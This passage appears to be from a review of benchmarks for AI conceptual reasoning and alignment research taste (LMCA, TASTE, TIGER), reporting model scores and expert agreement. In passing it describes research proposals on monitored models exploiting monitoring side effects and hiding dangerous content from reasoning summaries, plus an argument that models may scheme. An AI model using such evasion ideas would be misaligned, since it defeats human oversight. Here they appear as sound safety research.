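LMCA is about conceptual questions, which people can debate but have no accepted method for settling, such as whether a particular AI model is conscious. Cooper and colleagues argue that experts who disagree about the answer to such a question may still agree about how good an objection is, especially if they can see the text it responds to.

Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most total welfare. Suppose Alice defends it, and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when the amounts of welfare are infinite. His objection is hard to dispute, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. A utilitarian and an opponent could agree on both points.

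As evidence, they point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, though both sides often agree on which arguments are important. A result from law is less encouraging. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of model-written arguments and chose the one in each pair that was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. But the graduates were predicting persuasiveness, not soundness. Both arguments in a pair also took the same side of the same case, so many pairs may have been close in quality.

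A direct test would have the same people rate both conclusions and objections, to see which they agree on more. Cooper and colleagues didn't do this, but they mention a critique whose strength their raters largely agreed on despite holding opposite views about its conclusion.

### The seven ratings

Each entry in LMCA has a position text, which may be one line or many pages long, and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

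| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
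| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

In the rubric's numerical example of centrality, a position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that refuted X would reduce this to 50%, a drop of a third, so the critique's centrality is about a third.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. Cooper and colleagues score only this product because raters often can't say which of the two should be low. For example, a critique might say that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, lacks a property the critique calls essential. If approval voting does lack the property but the property matters little, a rater could call the attack central but weak, taking its target to be approval voting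 as a whole, or strong but peripheral, taking its target to be the claim that approval voting has the property.

This happened with a real critique of approval voting, namely that the system still forces people to vote strategically. Cooper rated the critique's centrality 0.50 and its strength 0.67, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, rated them 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall.

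The rubric also records decisions about what makes a critique good. Appeals to authority add no strength. Including a bad argument alongside a good one lowers correctness but usually not strength. A critique that refutes only one of a position's two equally plausible readings should score very low. A critique that points out an obvious loophole in a proposed alignment technique should score high even if the loophole is easy to close.

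Under that last rule, the invented researcher's objection to the lie detector would score well, even though adding some uninstructed lies would fix the experiment. She also suggested a low-effort test and said when to stop, but the rubric would give her little credit for either because it rewards refuting a position, not improving a project.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", meaning that it reaches a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its argument is roughly this:

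1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Two of the critiques begin with the same words, accepting that the argument is logically valid but denying that it derives an "ought" from an "is". According to one, the problem is that premise 1 already contains an "ought"; according to the other, it is that premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

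The objection to premise 1 is wrong. The premise only reports a belief, and it could be true even if Aunt Dahlia were mistaken about morality. Premise 2 brings in the moral claim by guaranteeing that she isn't mistaken. Oesterheld, Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order, gave these ratings:

| Rating | Objection to premise 1: experts | Objection to premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | Objection to premise 2: experts |
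|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Opus 4 wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, but then said that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through Aunt Dahlia's belief and praised the critique as devastating. This was one of its largest errors on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that including worked examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures.

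### One main rater

The 2025 version has 951 critiques of 442 positions. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, but Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and Oesterheld, the next most active, rated 211. Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers had models write many critiques, had their best model judges rate them, and then picked by hand from those the judges disagreed about or rated highly.

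Rating a short entry took 5 to 15 minutes, and *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that some critiques took more than half an hour. At ten minutes each, the ratings would have taken about 240 hours.

When two raters differed widely, they discussed the critique. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating and explain the change, but the dataset kept the original. Cooper also rechecked her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges. This check probably caught some mistakes, but it may also make the models look slightly better than they are, because it wouldn't catch mistakes that she and the models shared.

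The researchers measured agreement between two sets of ratings by taking a weighted average of the gaps between them, so identical ratings would score zero. The overall rating has half the weight, and the product of strength and centrality has a fifth. On the 209 critiques that Oesterheld and Cooper both rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. Nguyen's and Alexander Kastner's ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were.

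In a further test, four researchers rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Individual raters were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the group's final average before the meetings and between 0.058 and 0.069 away afterwards, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

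Cooper rechecked most of her ratings on these critiques before seeing anyone else's. This reduced the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, which suggests that over a third of the original gap came from oversight rather than a settled difference of opinion. These figures slightly overstate the improvement because the average includes her own final ratings.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the texts, and discussion resolved nearly all of them, but three stayed large. One was over a critique of the position that only active interference by other people can make somebody unfree, so poverty can't. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it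 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Most critiques in the dataset have only Cooper's rating, so nobody can tell how often hers would have been the minority view. The raters also knew each other and had discussed the rubric at length, and Cooper and colleagues accept that a different group might have agreed less.

### Comparing a model's ranking with an expert's

Scoring a model by how close its ratings are to the experts' would reward hedging. Suppose every critique deserves either 0 or 1, and a model can identify the right rating 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although its judgment is no better. Only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a constant guess of the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

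Cooper and colleagues therefore tested whether models put critiques in the right order. Their main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares every pair of critiques of the same position. There is no penalty if the model and the expert rate the same critique higher. If they rate different critiques higher, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two overall ratings. If the model rates both critiques equally, the penalty is half that difference. The researchers average the penalties over each position's pairs, then over all positions.

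For example, suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. The model correctly ranks the first critique above the second, but it wrongly ranks the third above both. The penalties for these two mistakes are the gaps between the expert's ratings, 0.5 and 0.1, so the model's error is (0 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.2. Because of this weighting, reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds little to the error. The expert's own preference between two such critiques might be noise.

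In 2025, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 against Cooper's ratings, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.115 and the older GPT-4o 0.146. The prompt explained the overall scale but contained no rated examples, so these figures measure how closely the models' judgment already matched Cooper's, not how well they could learn from her ratings.

Letting the same model reason for longer before answering made little difference:

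| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so none of these changes is clear. The researchers' best guess was that developers had trained extended reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that the skill didn't carry over to conceptual questions.

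### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The current scores come from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026), which combined LMCA with two newer benchmarks. Four of the six authors work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two at Anthropic. LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, and Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes LMCA's new scoring method as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, so the new scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 errors.

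ACCoRD tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences on conceptual questions are consistent. For example, the researchers ask a model how likely A is, then ask another instance of it how likely A and B are together. The second probability shouldn't be higher than the first. The index uses 567 such constraints, which the researchers checked by hand.

DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. They cover cases where somebody can accurately predict the agent's choice, or where the agent deals with near copies of itself. Random guessing would get 40% right, according to Epoch AI. Another 130 questions cover a model's attitudes, such as what it recommends in disputed cases, and don't count towards the score.

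LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two 20% each. Because expert ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The highest realistic index score is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). On August 10, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected the best models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling about a year later.

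Only the LMCA part of the index measures whether a model shares experts' judgment of arguments. A model could be perfectly consistent on ACCoRD and still be wrong, and the DTBench questions in the index have objectively correct answers. Models already score near the maximum on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because it would have needed that score to reach its total even with full marks on the other two benchmarks.

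### Giving models the ratings

Most published results with LMCA come from testing models against the ratings rather than giving models the ratings. For example, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used LMCA to check how training models to avoid risk had affected their conceptual reasoning.

Cooper and colleagues do show existing ratings to a model to score a new critique. One model writes a critique of a position that already has, say, three rated ones. Another model gets the rubric and those three as in-context examples, then rates the new critique. The researchers describe its ratings as fairly accurate but give no figure in their announcement. Accurate ratings would show that a model can apply recorded judgment when asked to rate a critique. An agent might still ignore the same judgment when choosing its next experiment, as Arcadia's agents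 ignored what researchers wanted.

The researchers hope that better conceptual reasoning will help models with safety work. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, a LessWrong post, williawa (2026) argues that it would do more to speed up scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals its developers don't want. Williawa thinks current models are already somewhat misaligned and are safe in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning. The objection applies much more to training models on the ratings than to using the ratings to test them.

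### Clues other than quality

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well on LMCA without following the arguments, just by picking up on signs of who wrote each critique. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves have a distinctive style and are almost always strong. The researchers hid each critique's source from the raters, except for some early ones, but raters could often tell when a model had written a critique, which may have influenced the ratings too.

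The Aunt Dahlia critiques are harder to separate in this way because they begin identically and make similar points. A fairer test would use many pairs like this, or compare only critiques by the same author. But in 2025 few positions had a good mix of strong and weak critiques, and many had only one critique or only bad ones.

LMCA also covers much more than alignment, including ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the first offer to share the dataset, described AI safety and decision theory as only a small minority of the entries, though their share was expected to grow. A model's overall score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it judges arguments about alignment. A researcher choosing between two proposals also has to consider their cost, their chance of working and what the field would learn from them, and the seven ratings cover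 none of these.

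## Alignment researchers' preferences between research proposals

TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, records which of two projects is more worth doing, a judgment that LMCA's ratings leave out. Ten AI safety researchers scored short research proposals, and Baig's team turned some of the scores into preference labels. They then tested whether 19 models could predict those labels, with and without the researchers' rubric and examples of their earlier ratings. No other experiment comes as close to testing both whether a record captures alignment researchers' taste and whether models can use it.

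### Where the proposals came from

Baig and colleagues wanted the preferences to be useful for automating safety research, so they had a model write the proposals. They started from 93 human-written proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. These covered methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they are working against their developers, models built to display a particular kind of misbehaviour, and ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors.

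Claude Opus 4.6 read each human proposal and inferred a question that might have prompted it. In one question, a team's defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks, but attacks unlike those in the test set keep getting through in practice, and the team asks what research would help. Baig and colleagues removed questions that were vague or gave away the original proposal's main insight, and added some of their own, ending with 45.

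Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Copies of the same model graded them in sets of four and kept the best of each set, which left 20. An agent then chose three of the 20, favouring proposals that resembled the human ones and using people's feedback on how varied the selection was. Opus 4.6 polished each one to about 250 words, which produced 135 proposals.

One proposal would test whether a monitored model can learn anything useful from side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. It would compare attacks by a model that knows only the monitoring rules with attacks by a model that has also read transcripts of its own earlier sessions. A further test would give the attacker the monitor's exact settings. If even that didn't help the attacker, the side effects wouldn't matter, at least for that kind of attack.

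This process probably made the proposals hard to tell apart, because the same model wrote all three for each question and copies of it had already removed those they rated as weak. The remaining differences in quality may mostly be ones that models are bad at detecting, which would make TASTE harder for models than an unfiltered set of proposals.

### Scoring alone, then in pairs

The ten researchers came through MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. They had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them rated the three proposals for each question. Each first worked alone, with the proposals side by side, and scored each one from 1 to 5. They also ranked the proposals, with ties allowed, and gave one confidence rating of weak, medium or strong for the whole question.

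The scale compares a proposal with what different people might have written:

| Overall score | Comparable to | Share of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An idea from an experienced full-time alignment researcher | 2% |
| 4 | An idea from a research fellow on a good day | 12% |
| 3 | A research fellow's ordinary idea | 37% |
| 2 | An idea that is weak for a person but surprisingly good for a model | 35% |
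| 1 | A typical idea from a model | 14% |

In the rubric, Baig and colleagues asked the researchers to overlook easily fixed faults, such as the choice of dataset, and to mark down proposals that added nothing to a well-known public paper. The researchers were also told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, because all the proposals did that well enough. They knew a model had written everything, and were warned in the rubric against simply picking out text that sounded like a model's.

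Some of the researchers had been fellows themselves, so to use the top of the scale they had to recognise work above their own usual level. Someone six months into the field might find it hard to tell a 4 from a 5.

After scoring the proposals alone, the four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then each researcher revised their scores. The two pairs didn't confer with each other about the proposals, so Baig and colleagues could use each pair to check the other.

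The researchers had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions and 60 minutes to discuss them, an average of six minutes of solo work and four of discussion per proposal.

### How often the researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two answers to the same question and compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. They left out ties, so people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

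| First researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

At first, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion slightly lowered agreement across all preferences, but it seems to have made strong confidence more informative. Researchers who still felt sure after talking to a colleague agreed with the other pair 68% of the time. This figure comes from only 58 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the rise from 59% could be luck.

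Averaging the partners' scores didn't have the same effect. When Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's first scores with their partner's, agreement was 57%. Averaging had worked well in Goldberg's study, but there 29 psychologists judged each patient, and all of them read the same 11 test scores correctly. If one of two researchers has misread a proposal, averaging only halves the error, whereas a conversation can remove it.

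### Filtering the labels

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from scores that researchers gave with strong confidence after discussion. They kept pairs of proposals only if the researcher had scored them at least two points apart. For answers to the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons.

To get more pairs of proposals, they also compared answers to different questions. They often had to draw one score at random for each proposal, because no researcher in the other pairs had scored both. For example, suppose a researcher gives proposal P a 4 and proposal Q a 2. The other pair of researchers for P's question gave it 2 and 4, and the other pair for Q's question gave it 3 and 1. P scores higher in three of the four possible draws (2 against 1, 4 against 3 and 4 against 1) and Q in one (2 against 3), so the expected agreement is 75%. Requiring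 a two-point gap raised agreement on these proposal pairs from 64% to 79%.

That gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Agreement was 77% on the 85 of these pairs where the other researchers' scores weren't tied.

The 77% depends on some fairly arbitrary choices. When Baig and colleagues removed surplus pairs at random instead of by a fixed rule, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Agreement was about 70% on the 52 pairs that included none of the four most common proposals. A more common measure, which requires the same second researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83%, but they could apply it to only 50 of the 92 pairs. They also tested their filters on the same data they used to calculate the final agreement, which may have inflated it slightly.

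More importantly, the 77% measures agreement on easy choices. Of the 285 comparisons between answers to the same question after discussion, only 18 (about 6%) involved both strong confidence and a two-point gap. An agent choosing among its own ideas would mostly face choices like the other 94%, where these researchers gave little consistent guidance.

The labels also took a lot of work. If every researcher used the full time, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each label in the benchmark.

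### One confident researcher

Keeping only confident judgments also meant that most of them came from confident people. One researcher, whom the paper calls R1, supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four of the ten researchers supplied none. Before the limit on appearances, R1 had supplied 110 of the 166 labels.

Dropping the researchers who agreed least with everyone else explains little of the increase from 53% to 68%. If each remaining researcher had kept their original rate of agreement, the change in the mix of people would have raised the figure only to about 56%. Most of the remaining researchers agreed with others more often when they still felt sure after discussion. Strong confidence was least informative for R1, one of the two people who supplied most of the labels, whose agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

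A model's score on TASTE therefore depends heavily on how well it predicts one person, R1. This weakens TASTE as a measure of what alignment researchers in general prefer, though it would not be a problem for a lab that wanted to copy R1's judgment.

### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarise each disagreement and classify its main cause. The share of disagreements attributed to each cause is approximate, since a model also devised the categories.

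| Main cause | Share of 129 disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |

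Clearer writing or a short conversation might settle the last four, which make up 37% of the total. The top two make up 44%, and people can still disagree about those after they understand each other. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple check of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it seemed like the natural first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a proposal that fitted earlier findings about jailbroken models lying. They understood each other, agreed to disagree, and left their rankings almost unchanged.

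Discussion resolved nearly all the large disagreements over LMCA's critiques. Proposals seem harder to agree on because a researcher also has to predict what an experiment will find and decide how much the answer matters. A direction document could partly address this by recording researchers' predictions. For example, a researcher might write "I expect probes trained on artificial lies to fail on real ones," which another researcher can dispute and an agent can test.

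### How well models predicted the labels

For each pair, a model estimated the probability that the researcher had given one proposal the higher score. Baig and colleagues asked each model four times per pair, showing the proposals in both orders and with and without the original questions, and averaged the answers. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 59%, and Grok 4.5 in 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the researcher least often, in 41% of pairs.

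With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 points, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way. A model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20. Fable 5 is at the edge of that range, and the other 18 models are inside it. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the best would have reached 60% more than a third of the time. The true margin is wider than 10 points because the pairs aren't independent, as four proposals account for 40 of them.

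Some other evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. In a harder version of the test, in which models scored one proposal at a time, it rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both versions.

The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, though both figures are uncertain. 100% isn't the right target for a model, because on 16 pairs most of the other researchers' scores disagreed with the label. A model that always agreed with the majority of those scores would match the label only about 75% of the time.

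More capable models didn't generally do better on TASTE. Claude Opus 5, which had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index that August, got 51%, while the much smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 got 56%. TASTE is too small to rank the two models reliably, but judging a project may draw on different abilities from judging an objection to an argument.

### Giving models the rubric and examples

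Baig and colleagues tested each model with no help, with the researchers' rubric, with examples of their ratings, and with both the rubric and the examples. The examples came from 30 of the 45 questions, and the team tested the model on pairs of proposals from the other 15. For each example question, the model saw all three proposals and the scores, rankings and comments that each researcher who reported medium or strong confidence gave before and after discussion. Most operators would have a much less detailed record.

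| Model | No help | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The rubric helped 15 of the 19 models. Adding examples to the rubric helped 12 models and hurt six, including all three Claude models in the table. Opus 5 did worst with examples alone, scoring 35%, which is low enough that the examples may have misled it.

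The record raised the models' average score from slightly below chance to slightly above it. The averages are less noisy than any single model's score, but every model judged the same 92 pairs, so an unlucky set of pairs would affect them all. The best result, Kimi K3's 66%, was 11 points below the researchers' agreement.

The models' explanations suggest why the examples didn't help more. Baig and colleagues asked for about 100 words of reasoning with each prediction, and found that models given examples often relied on simple habits they had spotted in a particular researcher. One model described R1 as a cautious scorer who mostly gave 3s, marked down work that relied heavily on synthetic data, and saved 4s for concrete security measurements. It then chose the proposal that better fitted this description, barely considering whether either project would teach anyone anything important.

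Baig and colleagues call this overfitting, but their instructions may have encouraged it. They told the model to predict one named researcher's taste and to study how harsh or lenient the scores were. A profile of R1's habits is a reasonable response to those instructions, particularly when R1 supplied so many of the labels. The profile would be much less useful to an agent judging a kind of project R1 had never rated.

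The team also asked models for their own opinion, giving them the rubric but not mentioning a particular researcher. Opus 5's agreement with the researchers rose from 51% to 62% when it wasn't trying to imitate them, while Fable 5's stayed at 60% and Grok 4.5's fell from 58% to 50%. With 92 pairs, Opus 5's 11-point change could be mostly noise.

Some models were also sensitive to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two changed Fable 5's probabilities by an average of 4 points, about as much as asking the same question again, but it changed Qwen3.7-Max's by 25. Averaging over both orders removes the direct effect on the result, but models with a larger order effect still tended to score lower.

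### Judging the answer instead of the idea

Models had particular trouble with the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. The rubric's instructions, for models and researchers alike, were not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. But according to Fable 5's classification of the models' explanations, 42% of predictions on these pairs rested mainly on this criterion, compared with 5% on pairs with different questions.

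Baig and colleagues then hid the question:

| Model | Same-question pairs, question shown | Same-question pairs, question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 53% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points for these five models. Hiding the question made no difference on average when the proposals answered different questions. With only 18 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points, but accuracy rose for all five models.

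The models did not follow the rubric's simple instruction to disregard the question, even though the rubric was in the prompt. Removing the question worked better. Developers train models to give people what they ask for, and that training may have outweighed one paragraph about what to ignore.

However, hiding the question only raised the models from well below chance to roughly chance, while the researchers in the other pair agreed with 82% of these labels. Fable 5's overall score also averages over a large difference between types of pairs. With the questions shown, it got 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions, not far below the researchers' 76%. These are presumably the easier comparisons for a model, because the proposals differ in topic as well as quality.

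An agent deciding what to do next usually has several answers to a single question, which is the situation where the models did worst.

### Novelty and importance

In a separate test, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable (easier for a small team to complete), and more novel. They correlated these answers with the models' own preferences and with the researchers' labels. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

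| Attribute, as scored by the model | Correlation with the model's own preference | Correlation with the researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models mostly preferred the proposal they rated as more important, but these ratings were only weakly related to the researchers' choices. The researchers tended to prefer the proposal that the models rated as more novel, while the models gave novelty almost no weight. Both groups tended to prefer projects that the models rated as harder to complete.

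Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but combine the information badly, and these models may have had a similar problem. Their novelty ratings apparently reflected something that mattered to the researchers, but the models didn't use it when choosing. Picking the proposal that a model rated as more novel might have matched the labels better than the model's own choice did. Baig and colleagues didn't report testing this rule, and a few proposals that appear in many pairs could account for much of the correlation.

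The team's written instructions wouldn't have revealed this preference. In its prompt for generating proposals, the team wrote that novelty has no intrinsic value and that impact is what counts. The rubric mentioned novelty mainly as a reason to mark down proposals that repeated published work. If the correlation is real, the researchers' choices contained information about their taste that was in neither document, just as the business students' grades contained information that was missing from their written rules.

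### Was the comparison fair?

A reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models hadn't, and that people's agreement rose clearly above chance only after discussion. One of the researchers behind TASTE accepted both points, but argued that a reasoning model should use extra thinking time more efficiently than it would use a simulated conversation, so varying the amount of reasoning was the more principled test. He also accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked, and expected that better prompts or agent set-ups could raise the models' scores.

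The figures support the reader's objection. Before discussion, researchers who felt sure and saw a gap of at least two points agreed with other researchers on only 59% of pairs of proposals with different questions. After discussion, they agreed on 79%. Fable 5's 60% overall looks much better next to the 59%, but those two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 59% compares noisy solo scores with other noisy solo scores, while the models had to match labels that discussion had already improved. It would be fairer to compare each researcher's initial solo scores with the final labels from the other pair of researchers, using the same proposals that the models judged, paired in the same way.

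Another reader thought that neither side had enough time. Ten minutes is short for judging a four-month project, and the models couldn't search the web. Web access might especially help in judging novelty, since unfamiliarity with earlier work caused 9% of the researchers' disagreements. More time could also reduce misreadings, but it might not resolve disagreements between people who expect a technique to work differently.

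TASTE is also limited by its raters' experience. None had more than four years in AI safety, and some rated topics outside their specialities. The people who wrote the 93 original proposals may have had more of the judgment that labs want to record, but they didn't supply the labels. Senior researchers might agree with each other more because they have seen more projects succeed and fail, or less if long experience has given them firmer and more distinctive views. Baig and colleagues recommend asking future raters only about their own narrow areas, which would help with gaps in knowledge at any level of seniority.

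Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the researchers may also have been wrong about which were better. Kanke notes that such judgments can change once people run the experiments. In an earlier study, reviewers rated models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers put the ideas into practice.

Models can do well at a related task, choosing which experiments to run, when the choices are scored by their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data. The model decided which experiments to run, and a separate agent coded and ran them. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

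Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in TASTE, so some of the contrast may reflect recent progress. TasteVal's tasks also favour models more than TASTE's do. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and an automatic score, and the model could learn from each experiment before designing the next. In TASTE, models had to choose between two plans for fuzzy tasks without seeing any results.

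### Putting model-written proposals before a selection panel

The system that produced TASTE's proposals was also an attempt to pass researchers' judgment to a model. Baig and colleagues had listened to experienced researchers grade similar proposals together, drawn up criteria from those sessions, and given them to the model that graded the drafts. Both the writing and the grading prompts also listed common faults, such as glossing over the hardest step or organising a project around invented categories. After reading a good proposal, a sceptic was supposed to know what to do differently depending on the result.

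To test whether this guidance improved the proposals, the team had researchers compare the system's proposals with ones Opus 4.6 wrote without the guidance, and separately with paraphrased human proposals. The researchers preferred the system's proposals about half the time in both comparisons. But they also agreed with each other only about half the time, and they didn't report their confidence or discuss their choices, so the test couldn't have detected a moderate improvement.

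In an earlier trial, in December 2025, the team used a different system to generate 40 proposals on keeping untrustworthy models under control. One team member narrowed them to three, and the other two members picked the best two. The team reformatted these, made small style edits, and entered both in the first selection round for the January 2026 Fellows Program. The other entries came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI, and the selectors didn't know that a model had written any of the proposals.

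One model-written proposal was to test which changes to the format of a model's reasoning make the written reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Examples of such changes were breaking a question into parts and asking the model to check its work. The proposal ranked last. Its first step was to build a taxonomy of possible changes, a habit that the team later described in its prompts as the most damaging in models' proposals.

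The other proposal ranked 37th out of 74. It concerned systems in which one model summarises another's reasoning so that people can monitor it. The project would test whether the monitored model could keep something dangerous out of the summary, for example by burying it in harmless text. The proposal started from a specific way the monitoring could fail, and it stated that the attacks might fail because the researchers had chosen them badly.

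None of the selectors noticed that either proposal came from a model. Baig and colleagues conclude, partly from this trial, that a model with some human selection can produce proposals that researchers consider comparable to other people's when they have up to 30 minutes to review them. They attribute this to both the limits of a quick review and the models' ability. Two proposals are too few to establish how often this would happen. The team also relied on its own taste to pick the best two of 40 proposals, and the selectors ranked one of those two last.

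## A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings

The models in TASTE read researchers' past ratings in a prompt and often learned only superficial habits from them. A developer can instead train a model on the ratings. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for two PhD researchers in *TIGER*, then used each researcher's model to teach a small language model to write research ideas that researcher would like. As with Goldberg's models of clinicians, the training used only the researchers' verdicts, so neither had to describe their taste.

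### Two thousand ratings per researcher

The team began with 400 research requests that people had submitted to Hypogenic AI, an AI research platform. One person asked for ideas on creating practice environments where language models learn to use software tools. Five language models of very different strengths each wrote one idea per request, for a total of 2,000.

Each researcher saw a request, a summary of the literature and several ideas, without knowing which model had written each idea. They rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it, and gave no reasons. Three AI models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also rated all 2,000 ideas, and Gu and colleagues used these models in place of people in many of the later tests.

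### From ratings to a ranking loss

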